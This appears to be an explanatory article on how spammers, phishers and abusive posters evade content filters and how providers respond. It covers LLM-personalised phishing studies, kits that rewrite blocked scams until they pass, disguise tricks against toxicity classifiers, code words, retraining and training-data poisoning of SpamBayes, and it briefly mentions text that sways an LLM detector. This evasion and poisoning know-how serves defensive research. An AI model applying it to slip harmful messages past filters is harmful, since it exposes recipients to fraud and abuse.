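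QR codes are now a common way to put the payload itself in a picture. The typed text contains no link to check, and the recipient opens the link on a phone, which is often outside the employer's protection. Microsoft detected 7.6 million QR-code phishing attacks in January 2026, 35% fewer than in December 2025. The number then rose to 18.7 million in March, the highest in at least a year, but that was about 0.7% of the 2.6 billion phishing emails it detected that month.

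By June the number had fallen to 8.3 million, about the level of mid-2025, according to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026). In early March, Microsoft and its partners had disrupted Tycoon2FA, a service that rents out phishing tools. The service's share of QR-code campaigns fell from 20% in March to 14% in June. If its share of messages was similar, the drop in its own messages accounts for only about a quarter of the total decline, and Microsoft's figures don't explain the rest.

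Most of the codes arrive inside attachments. In March, 70% of the attacks used PDF files, 24% used Word documents and 5% had the code in the email itself. By June, PDF files had fallen to 58%, Word documents had risen to 40%, and codes in the email itself had almost disappeared. Microsoft thinks attackers rotate between formats, much as spammers did in 2007.

Attackers have also gone back to making each copy different. In a tax-themed campaign that Microsoft described in 2026, each attached document contained the recipient's name, and the link in its QR code contained the recipient's email address, so a fingerprint of one attachment would not match the next.

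QR codes are easier for a filter to read than distorted words. The victim's phone has to decode the pattern, so software on the mail server can decode it too, and if the attacker distorts the code too much, the phone can't read it. The filter mainly has to find the code, which means opening each attachment and rendering its pages. It can then check the link like any other. But some phishing sites put a CAPTCHA in front of the fake sign-in page, so a program that follows the link may never reach that page.

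### What image-reading models change

The distortions of 2006 worked because people read damaged text much better than software did. Current language models that accept images have removed most of that advantage. They can read coloured, broken or tilted letters and recognise that a picture imitates a bank's sign-in page. A provider no longer needs a separate detector for each kind of distortion.

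A filter that can read the image still can't always distinguish a fraudulent message from a real one. Employers and banks send legitimate QR codes, and a good imitation may differ from the real message only in where the link leads.

The larger obstacle is cost. Swidler reported that Postini, Google's business mail filter, blocked about a billion messages a day in 2007. If a model took one second per message, it would need about 11,600 machines running around the clock to read that many. Sada and colleagues measured 13 seconds per article for a language model reading text alone, and at that speed the same job would need about 150,000 machines. Providers can use smaller models and faster hardware, but few would spend this much on messages that a list of known spam sources can block almost for free.

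In 2006, Fumera and colleagues suggested two ways to reduce computation that also apply to today's models. The filter can read images only when faster checks are inconclusive. If those checks classify 99% of the billion messages, the one-second model needs only about 116 machines. The filter can also store each image's text with its fingerprint, so it reads identical copies only once.

That store doesn't help with personalised attachments, because each one has a new fingerprint. Near-duplicate matching could avoid some of the repeated work, but it is risky with QR codes because two documents can look almost the same while their codes lead to different sites. The filter therefore still has to decode every code.

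## Writing a new message with a language model

Misspellings, hidden stories and distorted pictures leave something odd in a message that a filter can look for. A sender with a language model needs none of these tricks. Suppose the model turns the mortgage offer into a different short business note for each recipient, and one of them reads, "Hello Anna, could we put the lower home-loan rate on Thursday's agenda? The figures are on our page. Thanks." This note contains "agenda" and "thanks" but neither "cheap" nor "mortgage", so the invented filter gives it a score of −2.0.

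A language model can write a spam note in which the innocent words are part of the offer. A filter can't strip those words out as hidden text, and if it scores the note in parts, no part looks like spam. Spammers could always write such notes by hand, but writing one for each recipient was too much work for most of them.

### What the filter loses and what it keeps

Fingerprints, near-duplicate matching and user reports all depend on many people getting roughly the same message. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) reports that the security company Huntress found no two identical lures in hundreds of phishing incidents. Huntress took this as a sign that the attackers used generative AI. But the image spammers of 2006 also made every copy different, with much simpler software, so the variation isn't proof.

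Clumsy grammar was also a useful warning sign, but language models rarely produce it. Suspicious words may become less useful as a sign too. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (Eskandarian, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) compared the vocabulary of phishing emails with that of legitimate ones, giving more weight to rarer words. The vocabulary of phishing emails written by language models was closer to that of legitimate emails than the vocabulary of older phishing emails was. The researchers had generated these emails to get past traditional filters, so the comparison shows what a model can do but doesn't measure what attackers typically send.

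The attacker still has to ask for something, usually through a link, and has to send the message from somewhere. The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026) describes an attacker who wrote to more than 30 estate agents at one company. Each agent heard from a different account, about a different property, in different words, but every conversation ended with the same request to join a video meeting. Each conversation on its own looks like an ordinary customer inquiry, but a filter that compares all of them could detect the shared request.

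The other two signals were weaker in this case. The senders used real mailboxes with no history of contact with the agents, and at least one meeting link began with a genuine google.com address that redirected to an unrelated site. The example comes from Proofpoint, which sells email security. The main reason to think a model wrote the messages is their variety.

Virus Bulletin found similar problems in its September 2026 test. One hard case was a German payment reminder sent through Amazon's mail service from a domain that passed the sender checks. The linked page checked the visitor's browser and time zone before redirecting them, so an automated link checker could easily miss the danger. Even so, Bitdefender GravityZone Premium caught 99.970% of phishing and 99.994% of spam, with no false positives. These figures cover all the test mail, so they don't show how many machine-written messages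 it caught, but they don't suggest that fluent prose has made complete filters useless.

### An experiment at a German university

The largest experiment on personalised phishing, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), measured how 7,741 employees of a German university responded to test emails sent as part of the university's regular phishing training. The researchers searched the web for each person's email address and found public information about 4,010 of them. Language models then extracted relevant details from the first five search results, wrote a short profile, chose a plausible sender from a set of invented ones and composed an email. Typical subjects were conference invitations and requests to collaborate.

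Personalised emails written by the models got 10.0% of recipients to click the link, compared with 3.7% for generic emails written by a model and 4.1% for generic emails written by a person. Czybik and colleagues report that personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of 2.74.

This probably overstates what personalisation achieved, because the groups contained different kinds of people. Personalised emails went only to people with public information, while most of the generic ones went to people without any. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people with public information, which allows a fairer comparison:

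| Email | No public information | Short profile | Medium profile | Long profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by models | not sent | 12.7% | 12.1% | 6.3% |
| Generic, written by a model | 3.2% | 7.6% | 7.2% | 5.6% |
| Generic, written by a person | 4.0% | 3.3% | 6.1% | 5.3% |

Among people with public information, the average click rate was about 10.4% for personalised emails, 6.8% for the model's generic email and 4.9% for the person's generic email. Personalisation therefore raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.1. Each generic rate in those three columns is based on only about 100 people, so the true factor could easily be higher or lower. The subject may also have mattered, because the person's generic email was a password notice much like those in the university's earlier training, and staff may have recognised it.

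Emails based on long profiles worked worst, which surprised the researchers. They found that the models paraphrased more when given more material, so the emails contained fewer concrete details. But the differences were small. The typical email reused 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% of the words in a shorter one. Another possible explanation is that people with a large public presence are warier of invitations from strangers.

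A person still did much better than the models. A senior researcher wrote 100 personalised emails, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each, or nearly 12 hours in total. Of the 99 people who received one, 24 clicked. The models took about 45 seconds per email on a single graphics card, and all 4,010 emails cost about $120, or $0.03 each.

Czybik and colleagues used small models that they could run themselves, and consider their click rates a lower bound. In an earlier, smaller experiment, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), 54% of recipients clicked on fully automated emails and the same share clicked on emails by human experts, against 12% for a control group. Its 101 participants, split into four groups, were volunteers who had told the researchers their fields of interest. The university staff in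 Czybik and colleagues' study hadn't volunteered and had received a warning a week before the first email, so the absolute rates of the two studies aren't comparable.

Neither set of click rates measures how well the emails evade filters. In the university experiment, the spam filter was set to accept everything from the sending server. Czybik and colleagues do report that the university's commercial filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails when exposed to the attacks. But they give no figure for generic phishing sent in the same way, so it is unclear whether the personalised text or an unremarkable sender explains the result. They also note that the campaign reused its invented sender names, so a filter could have blocked emails under those names once somebody noticed the pattern.

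Personalisation may also make such patterns harder to notice. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to judge simulated phishing emails written by a model. Each additional level of personal detail raised the odds that a participant would intend to click by 28%, which would turn a 10% chance into about 12%. As personal detail increased, participants who did not intend to click were also less likely to say they would report the email and more likely to say they would delete it. People who know they are judging phishing emails may behave differently at work, but if real users do the same, providers will receive fewer reports of personalised phishing emails, which are the ones they most need to see.

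### Kits that rewrite blocked messages

A sender who writes every message from scratch gives up one advantage of the test set attack, the ability to resend a message that got through. If each new message has an independent chance r of being misclassified, only a share r of them gets through on average. The sender can improve on this by having the model write variations on a message that has already got through, since these are more likely to succeed than a new message. No two variations need to be identical.

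Criminals can apparently buy software that does something similar. *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a $6,000 kit that tests phishing emails against spam filters and has a chatbot rewrite the blocked ones until they pass. The kit also removes patterns typical of machine-written text. In principle this is a query attack like Lowd and Meek's, except that the model changes the whole message instead of adding one word at a time.

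Varonis, a security vendor, published this description in November 2026. Varonis' *SpamGPT* had described an earlier kit, priced at $5,000, that checked whether test messages reached the inbox. Both Varonis, which sells protection against such attacks, and the kit's makers have reason to exaggerate. A price and a list of features don't show how often the rewritten messages get through to real victims.

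Rewriting also works only against the part of the filter that checks the text. If the filter blocks a message because of its link or sender, the attacker needs a new website or account instead. The kit may not be able to detect which part of the filter blocked the message, so it could make many attempts to improve text that was never the problem.

### How much real spam is machine-written

Researchers from Barracuda, Columbia University and the University of Chicago estimated that by April 2025 at least 51% of spam was machine-written, but only about 14% of the emails in which a fraudster poses as a manager or business partner. Because nobody can tell for certain who or what wrote a given email, they checked their detection software on emails from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. People had almost certainly written those emails, so the researchers counted any that the software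 attributed to a model as mistakes, and allowed for such mistakes in their estimates.

Attackers seem to use language models mostly to polish their emails. The lead author told Columbia Engineering that attackers were improving the quality of their emails "rather than altering attack strategies". Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that they also appear to test different wordings to see which get past defences and attract more clicks, as advertisers do.

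The sample contained only emails that Barracuda had detected as malicious, so it can't show whether machine-written spam gets through more often than other spam. If it does, the machine-written share would be higher among the emails Barracuda missed, and the true overall share would be above 51%.

Researchers at Teesside University tested email filters with 63 emails, using GPT-4 to write the phishing. Gmail and Outlook let more of the phishing through than Yahoo. The test is too small to rank the services, and it doesn't show how much would have got through if a person had written the phishing.

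### Language models as detectors

Defenders can use the same models to read incoming mail. A model can recognise an unusual request for a password even when it is phrased in words that no spammer has used before, which a table of word weights can't do. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025) gave 1,000 phishing emails and 1,000 legitimate ones to three models from 2024 and 2025. GPT-4o classified 95% correctly, Claude Sonnet 4 classified 94% and Grok-3 classified 88%.

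They then had GPT-4o rewrite 189 phishing emails in polished business language. The models had caught nearly all of the originals. Grok-3 still caught every rewritten email, while GPT-4o missed 4.2% and Claude Sonnet 4 missed 12.7%. Better prose therefore weakened detection somewhat, but far less than good words weakened the older filters. Text addressed to the detecting model can also sway its verdict, but did so in only a minority of these tests.

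An accuracy of 95% sounds better than it is, because half of the test emails were phishing. Let p be the share of phishing in the mail, c the share of phishing that the detector catches and f the share of legitimate mail that it wrongly flags. The share of flagged messages that really are phishing, called precision, is

precision = p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

A detector that catches 95% of phishing and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate mail has a precision of 95% if half of the mail is phishing. Precision falls to 68% if a tenth of the mail is phishing, and to about 2% if one message in a thousand is. At that last rate, the detector flags roughly 50 legitimate messages for every phishing email it catches.

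Hasan and colleagues saw this when they tested the models on 180 legitimate emails and 20 phishing emails. Precision ranged from 34% to 84%, depending on the model and its instructions, and averaged 68%, as the formula predicts. Results were worse in languages other than English. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 2.4% of legitimate emails in English, but an average of 24.1% after they were translated into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. Even 2.4% is far too high for a mail service, although newer models may well do better.

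Some messages can't be judged from their text alone, however good the model. Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, collected 2,742 real messages and posts, many from people who had asked on Reddit whether something was a scam. They labelled 802 (29%) "uncertain" because even experts couldn't decide without details such as the sender's address or where a link led.

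The best of nine older models correctly labelled messages "scam", "clean" or "uncertain" about 65% of the time. Always answering "scam" would have scored 47%. The messages came from Reddit, where people post the ones that puzzle them, so they are harder to classify than ordinary mail. But personalised phishing emails are meant to be puzzling in the same way. The models also did better on unfamiliar scams than a smaller network trained for the task.

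Information from outside the text also helps in email. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) describes a collection of 3,300 real emails and 19,800 variations that a language model wrote from them. Gemini 3.1 Pro and a model from the Qwen family detected phishing well without training examples, but their results depended on whether they also received data about the message, such as its sender. They had more trouble separating spam from legitimate mail. Whether an advertisement is spam depends partly on whether the recipient asked for it, which the text usually doesn't show.

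Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company with an email filter, uses language models on live mail, but the models do not make the final decision. *From reactive to proactive* (Cloudflare, 2026) explains that they sort unwanted emails into types, such as false sales offers. Cloudflare then uses the sorted emails to train a smaller, faster classifier for each troublesome type. The filter uses that classifier's score along with the sender's reputation, the behaviour of the links and past messages. This avoids most of the cost of running a large model on every email and lets the company find new kinds of wording before customers complain.

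Cloudflare's customers reported an average of 965 missed sales-type phishing emails per day in the third quarter of 2025 and 769 in the fourth, a fall of 20%. Cloudflare says the number fell by another two-thirds in early 2026. These are the vendor's own figures, and they count customer reports rather than all missed emails. Attackers may have sent fewer such emails. Some of the decline could also come from better-written attacks, if people report convincing phishing less often, as Francia and colleagues found in their survey.

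## Abusive posts and the filters of social platforms

A spam message has to bring its sender a click, a reply or a sale. An abusive post usually has nothing to sell and no link for the platform to check, because the harm is in what it says. Most people who post abuse also make no money from it, so they aren't limited by the need for profit as spammers are.

How much a writer can disguise an abusive post depends on who reads it. A spam recipient won't puzzle over a garbled mortgage offer, but the victim of an insult will probably recognise it however oddly it is spelled. A willing audience may enjoy working out what a post means. Bystanders are more like spam recipients, so a writer who wants to reach them has to keep the post readable.

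Abusive writers also get feedback more easily than spammers, who need test accounts to find out what reaches an inbox. Someone who posts a comment can often see at once whether the platform has removed it and, if it has, try another spelling.

### The early tests, 2017 and 2018

Perspective, a service from Google and its sister company Jigsaw, scores comments for toxicity, meaning rudeness or disrespect that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Its developers trained it on millions of comments that panels of ten people had rated. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) altered nine toxic phrases from its demonstration website by slightly misspelling the insulting words or putting dots or spaces between the letters. These changes lowered the phrases' scores from between 79% and 91% to between 2% and 20%.

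The website showed the exact score for every attempt, which gives an attacker more information than the yes-or-no answers in Lowd and Meek's query attacks. A misspelling that worked in one phrase was also likely to work in others, so an attacker could collect the successful ones in a dictionary.

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, tested more kinds of change. They rebuilt seven hate-speech models from earlier research, trained on Wikipedia comments or Twitter posts, and altered the hateful posts in six ways. The table shows F1 scores for two of the models. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of hateful posts caught and the share of flagged posts that were hateful. The "retrained" columns are for models whose training data also included altered posts.

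| Change to the hateful posts | Character pieces, Wikipedia | Retrained | Whole words, Twitter | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | – | 0.70 | – |
| Two inner letters swapped | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Digits in place of letters | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| Spaces added inside words | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| All spaces removed | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 10 to 50 common English words added | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
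| 10 to 50 words from harmless posts added | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.69 |

Removing the spaces from a post turns it into one unknown word, which gives a word-based model no information for classifying it. Retraining doesn't help, because every post becomes a different unknown word. A character-based model can avoid the problem if the spaces are deleted from all text before training and scoring, a change that lowered F1 by at most 0.03.

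By 2018 Google had updated Perspective, and it now gave the altered phrases of Hosseini and colleagues higher toxicity scores, between 38% and 94%. Gröndahl and colleagues then tried a new combination of changes, removing the spaces from the original phrases and adding the word "love". All nine phrases scored 37% or less, which Perspective labelled as unlikely to be toxic.

Friendly words don't make an insult harmless, so Gröndahl and colleagues suggested looking only for hateful content and ignoring the rest. Jorgensen and colleagues had tried the equivalent for spam, but their filter missed much more ordinary spam.

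These results are now of historical interest, because Perspective API will close after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Chance and Chang (2026) report in *Policy Over Purpose* that platforms are turning to language models instead.

### How newer filters cope with disguised abuse

At least one filter in recent use is not much better than the models of 2018. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod, which screens live chat on the streaming site Twitch. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they sent more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets to private streams. At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful comments.

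AutoMod seemed to depend heavily on slurs. About 90% of the hateful messages it missed contained no swear words. When the researchers replaced the name of the targeted group with a slur in 110 missed messages, AutoMod caught every one. They also had a language model disguise 50 offensive expressions in six ways. AutoMod caught all the undisguised versions but as few as 4% of the disguised ones, depending on the method. It recognised some very common slurs in every form except spelled backwards.

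Abusive Twitch users therefore rarely need to disguise their messages, since leaving out slurs is usually enough to get past the filter. Language models given Twitch's guidelines as instructions caught far more hate of this kind, but live chat has to be moderated quickly.

Disguises still affect language models, though less severely. In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote abusive and harmless Chinese posts by splitting characters into their visible parts or replacing the parts with similar symbols from other scripts. People could identify 99% of the altered characters when shown them in isolation. In tests of twelve models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the disguises raised the miss rate for abusive posts by 6.1 percentage points and the false-alarm rate for harmless posts by 4.7 points.

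On the disguised posts, the models kept only 75.7% of the decisions they had got right on the original text. But overall accuracy fell by only 5.0 points, so many wrong decisions must have become right. Some of this instability probably comes from borderline posts, since the people who labelled the posts often disagreed. Warning the models about the disguises raised the share of correct decisions they kept by at most 1.5 points.

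Ordinary English respellings may cause even less trouble. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, altered 20 false statements about COVID-19 in seven ways and by five amounts. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, still flagged more than 80% of the statements when about half the words had odd spellings. The statements were misinformation, not abuse, but the spelling problem is much the same. Rewording is harder to catch. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which detectors often failed on subtle or paraphrased hate.

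### Code words

Algospeak is language that people alter to get past a platform's algorithms while staying clear to other people, such as "seggs" for "sex" on TikTok. A community adopts a substitute for a restricted word, and when the platform restricts the substitute too, the community moves on to another.

Instagram blocked searches for several tags that promoted eating disorders and put warnings on others. *#thyghgapp* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016) examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that users had switched to respelled versions of the restricted tags, and that the new spellings became increasingly complex. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) found in more than two million Instagram posts that respelling in the pro-eating-disorder community also became more frequent over time.

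Posts with the respelled tags discussed self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts from the wider community, according to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016). This comparison doesn't establish that the ban was to blame, despite the university's headline, because the people who took the trouble to learn the new tags may already have been the most seriously ill. Chancellor suggested leaving the tags searchable, but first showing links to organisations that offer help and suggesting search terms related to recovery.

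A ban on exact tags is easy to avoid, though a filter that compares character pieces would catch many of the new spellings. But a community can also borrow an ordinary word, which is much harder to block than "V1agra". Suppose one group starts using "pelican" as an insult, so that it appears in 20 of every 1,000 abusive posts and 10 of every 1,000 other posts. The ratio is 2 to 1, which gives the word a weight of only 0.7. If 1% of all posts are abusive, then among 100,000 posts the word appears in 20 abusive ones and 990 innocent ones. A platform that removed them all would delete about 50 innocent posts for each abusive one.

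Code words also worked best in the tests of Fillies and colleagues. For six of the seven language models, replacing about two or three of the most important words was enough to get half of the false statements through. But an unfamiliar code word can confuse the audience as well as the filter. The paper describes the writer's choice as finding the amount of change d that maximises

U(d) × (1 − D(d))

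The expected share of readers who receive and understand a disguised post is U × (1 − D), where U is the share of readers who can understand it and D is the probability that the filter catches it. If 90% of readers can understand a lightly disguised post and the filter catches 80% of such posts, the result is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If a heavier disguise lowers those figures to 60% and 30%, the result is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.

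To estimate U, the researchers asked language models to restore the original words. GPT-4o-mini succeeded only 40% of the time when the sentence contained a single code word. No people took part, so the test gives little evidence about U in a community that already knows the code, where it stays high even when outsiders understand nothing. A writer who wants a large audience has to teach the code to newcomers, and moderators can learn it at the same time.

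### The cost to innocent speakers

A filter that catches more variants of abuse and more hints at it will usually block more innocent posts too. Perspective had this problem from the start. When Hosseini and colleagues negated the nine insults, for example by writing that some people were not stupid, the phrases still received toxicity scores between 65% and 84%. Gröndahl and colleagues raised the score of "I love you" from 2% to 77% by adding a swear word.

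In 2024, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services (*Lost in Moderation*, 2025). On one collection of short posts, the services wrongly flagged between 41% and 77% of the harmless ones. They often treated the name of a group, such as "black", as a sign of hate. In one test, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

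The thresholds were part of the problem. On a collection of hateful statements without slurs, Perspective wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless statements but missed 75% of hateful ones. It scored a random hateful statement higher than a random harmless one 83% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught much more hate but also wrongly flagged more harmless statements. Hartmann and colleagues want the companies to give customers better advice on setting thresholds.

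Reclaimed slurs are especially difficult for filters, because outsiders may use a word to insult a group while its members use it with pride or affection. Chance and Chang tested nine systems on 300 posts containing a racial, a homophobic or a sexist slur. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. The systems' agreement with these judgments ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The systems did worst on the racial slur, which Black communities have reclaimed.

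One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use, though it was designed for requests to chatbots, not social media posts. The test was also hard for any filter that uses only text, because the annotators were told to assume that the writer belonged to the group, which a platform often can't know.

Instructing a filter to allow reclaimed language helps only partly. Chance and Chang added a sentence to this effect to the instructions of Google's ShieldGemma model. The model's average estimate of the probability that a post broke the rules fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. It blocked fewer innocent posts, but at a greater risk of missing real abuse.

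People who write in a dialect face a similar problem. Hartmann and colleagues cite research by Maarten Sap and colleagues that found features of African American English were more strongly associated with hate speech than features of white-aligned English. Treating unusual spelling as a warning sign could make this worse. An email filter can safely treat invisible characters inside a word as suspicious. But Wang and colleagues warn platforms against blocking text just because it looks odd, since dialect, mixed scripts and playful typography are not harmful in themselves.

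The companies mainly answer that people should check what the software flags. Jigsaw advises against fully automatic moderation because its models make mistakes. Twitch's guidelines allow sensitive words "in an empowering way" when the intent is clear, and streamers can adjust AutoMod or approve messages it has held back. But Shukla and colleagues found that at a medium setting AutoMod flagged 89.5% of educational or empowering sentences containing sensitive words, and at the strictest setting 98.5%. A moderator in a busy chat would have to approve nearly all of them by hand.

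### Reports, appeals and account penalties

User reports can give a platform information that isn't in the text of a post. The victim of a coded insult usually knows what it means and who sent it, even if the code is new to the filter. Reports are much less useful when everyone who sees a post approves of it, as in a closed group that shares the same code. Hostile users can also report innocent posts, so the platform still has to check the reports.

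Appeals let innocent writers supply missing context. They matter because abuse is usually rare, so most of the posts a filter flags may be innocent, as can happen with phishing detectors. A platform could frustrate attackers by hiding removals from the posts' writers, but innocent writers would then not know to appeal.

Account penalties make it harder to keep testing the filter. Hosseini and colleagues suggested temporarily blocking users after several failed attempts. If a filter catches 90% of a writer's attempts, the writer needs ten on average to get one through. With a permanent ban after three removals, the chance of success before the ban is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, so the writer needs nearly four accounts on average. This assumes that each attempt has the same independent chance of success, but a practised writer would learn from failures.

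Platforms can also penalise accounts for behaviour that rewording doesn't change, such as how often they post or whom they contact. Gröndahl and colleagues pointed out that none of their attacks would affect a detector of this kind. Twitch repeatedly banned the accounts that Shukla and colleagues used for their audit, even though the accounts kept to its limits on posting speed. The researchers suspected that Twitch's anti-fraud measures were responsible. They had to create about 30 accounts to finish the audit, and each needed an email address and a phone number. Someone with a long-standing account and many followers has more to lose from a ban than someone who can easily open another.

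## Retraining the filter and trying to anticipate the attacker

Most of the tricks described so far lose their value once the filter has learned from enough examples. Providers therefore retrain their filters on recent labelled messages, including some that got through. When a new trick gets spam into inboxes, recipients or analysts mark the messages as spam, the provider retrains the filter, and the senders have to find another trick.

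### What retraining does to the weights

Suppose that "agenda", which has a weight of −1.0 in the invented filter, occurs in 27 of every 1,000 legitimate messages and 10 of every 1,000 spam messages. Spammers then start adding it to another 17 of every 1,000 spam messages. The word is now equally common in spam and legitimate mail, so if the provider retrains the filter on this mail, the weight becomes zero, even though the campaign makes up less than 2% of all spam. If "thanks" loses its weight in the same way, "cheap mortgage agenda thanks" scores 2.5 instead of 0.5, and the filter blocks it.

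The weight changes much less if most of the training mail is old. If the provider adds one week of new mail to 51 weeks of mail from before the campaign, the rate of "agenda" in spam rises only from 10 to about 10.3 per 1,000, and its weight is still −0.96. Lowd and Meek avoided this problem by adding several copies of each new message to the training data.

They tested retraining on the two filters they had attacked with good words. They took the spam in half of their test messages and added words to each one at random from a list of 1,000 good words, stopping as soon as the message got through. If 100 words weren't enough, they left the message as it was. They added this half to the original training data, retrained the filters and attacked them again with the other half. The table shows how the attack changed the amount of spam that each filter blocked:

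| Filter | Good words used | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | First found | −62.52% | +0.02% |
| Naive Bayes | Most powerful | −87.22% | +1.38% |
| Logistic regression | First found | −99.76% | +0.30% |
| Logistic regression | Most powerful | −99.94% | −0.15% |

The attack left logistic regression blocking almost no spam. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack, and they did as well as before on unaltered spam.

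Lowd and Meek tested the retrained filters only on the word lists the filters had just learned from. They did not query the filters again to find new good words, so the experiment shows that retraining cancels a known list, but not that it makes the next list harder to find. They called the experiment preliminary, but still concluded that "the only remedy we know of is frequent retraining". They assumed, and hoped, that providers could retrain faster than spammers could find new words, though Lowd and Meek's own quickest search had needed only a few thousand queries.

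Retraining also does little against a trick that leaves the filter with nothing to learn from, because retraining changes the weights of the tokens but usually not the rules for splitting a message into tokens. Zdziarski argued in 2008 that spammers were now attacking these rules. Every copy of a filter program splits text in the same way, so spammers could find its weaknesses by trial and error.

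Zdziarski proposed a filter that also learns how to split text. It records which characters tend to occur in tokens that are strong evidence for or against spam, and uses the other characters as separators. In one of his examples, the filter produced the token "igh", which matches "High", "H-IGH" and a version with an H made of punctuation marks. He gave several such examples but no error rates.

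### How quickly a provider can react

To retrain the filter, the provider first needs messages labelled as spam or legitimate. Gmail relies heavily on users pressing the "Report spam" button, but Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen reported in *The War Against Spam* (2007) that many people seldom or never did so. Users report only mistakes, so the provider has to guess which unreported messages were legitimate. Suppose 1,000 copies of a new spam message reach inboxes and 30 recipients report it. If the provider treats all unreported inbox mail as legitimate, it labels 970 copies as legitimate and 30 as spam, and retraining makes the filter more likely to let the message through.

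To avoid this, Google's engineers chose their training messages by rules of thumb and used methods that learn from labelled and unlabelled mail together. They also wanted users to report more of the legitimate mail the filter had blocked. Sorting the spam folder by score would have made such mail easier to find, but it would also have let spammers see how close their test messages had come to getting through.

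Experts can label messages more reliably than users, but *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection, calls expert labelling costly and time-consuming. Language models can now do some of this work. Google said in December 2024 that its new model reviewed 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day.

To catch new attacks, the provider has to retrain the filter and check the new version before using it. A filter that counts words can learn from a message by updating a few counts, but a large neural network takes much longer to retrain. In *Building a System to Automatically Retrain and Launch Models*, the security company Abnormal AI describes retraining its whole system on the newest attacks as one of its most successful ways of keeping up.

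Many campaigns are over before any of this can happen. At a security conference in 2019, Google said that small "boutique" phishing campaigns lasted about seven minutes and bulk campaigns about 13 hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA*. The next table gives the average share of a campaign's messages that go out before the next retraining. It assumes that the campaign starts at a random time and sends at a steady rate, and that the provider already has the labels it needs:

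| Time between retrainings | Bulk campaign (13 hours) | Small campaign (7 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 96% | over 99% |
| One day | 73% | over 99% |
| One hour | 4% | 94% |

Hourly retraining would stop most of a bulk campaign but hardly any of a small one. The filter has to catch small campaigns without having seen them before, and it often can. Google (2019) reported that 68% of the phishing emails Gmail blocked each day were new variations. Most were probably similar to earlier emails, since the conference speaker said attackers had only tweaked them so they wouldn't be identical. The figure covers only blocked emails, so it doesn't show how many new variations got through.

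A provider can also remove messages after delivery. Microsoft keeps scanning delivered email for several days and moves newly recognised phishing and malware to quarantine. It offers the same protection for Teams chat messages, which it extended to another of its plans in January 2026. Removal helps everyone who hasn't yet opened the message, but not someone who has already typed a password into a fake page.

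The large providers don't appear to publish how often they retrain, but statements from Google and Microsoft suggest that updates are frequent. *Challenges faced while training an AI to combat abuse*, a post by a Google researcher, explains that new attacks make old training data obsolete and force providers to retrain continuously. Microsoft describes a language model for detecting phishing that "progressively learns" from thousands of real attempts.

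### Poisoned training mail

Attackers can mislead a filter that learns from incoming mail by sending messages designed to corrupt its training. Researchers call this poisoning. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed how to poison SpamBayes, assuming that an organisation retrains the filter regularly, perhaps weekly, on all the mail it receives.

In the paper's main attack, the attacker sends emails that contain an entire dictionary. The organisation correctly labels them as spam, and retraining makes every word in them more suspicious, including words used in legitimate mail. If poisoning raises the weight of "thanks" to zero in the invented filter, the word no longer offsets "mortgage" in a bank's letter, and the filter blocks the letter. If the filter blocks enough legitimate mail, users may turn it off, letting all the spammer's messages through.

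Nelson and colleagues made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail by adding only 101 attack emails to about 10,000 training messages, or 1%. The attack used 90,000 common words from Usenet discussions. A dictionary of 98,568 words did less damage because it lacked the slang and common misspellings that people use in email.

The 1% figure understates the attack's size because the emails were very long. When the attacker controlled 2% of the messages, the Usenet emails contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the other training mail combined. A provider could probably weaken the attack greatly by limiting how much text the filter learns from any one message.

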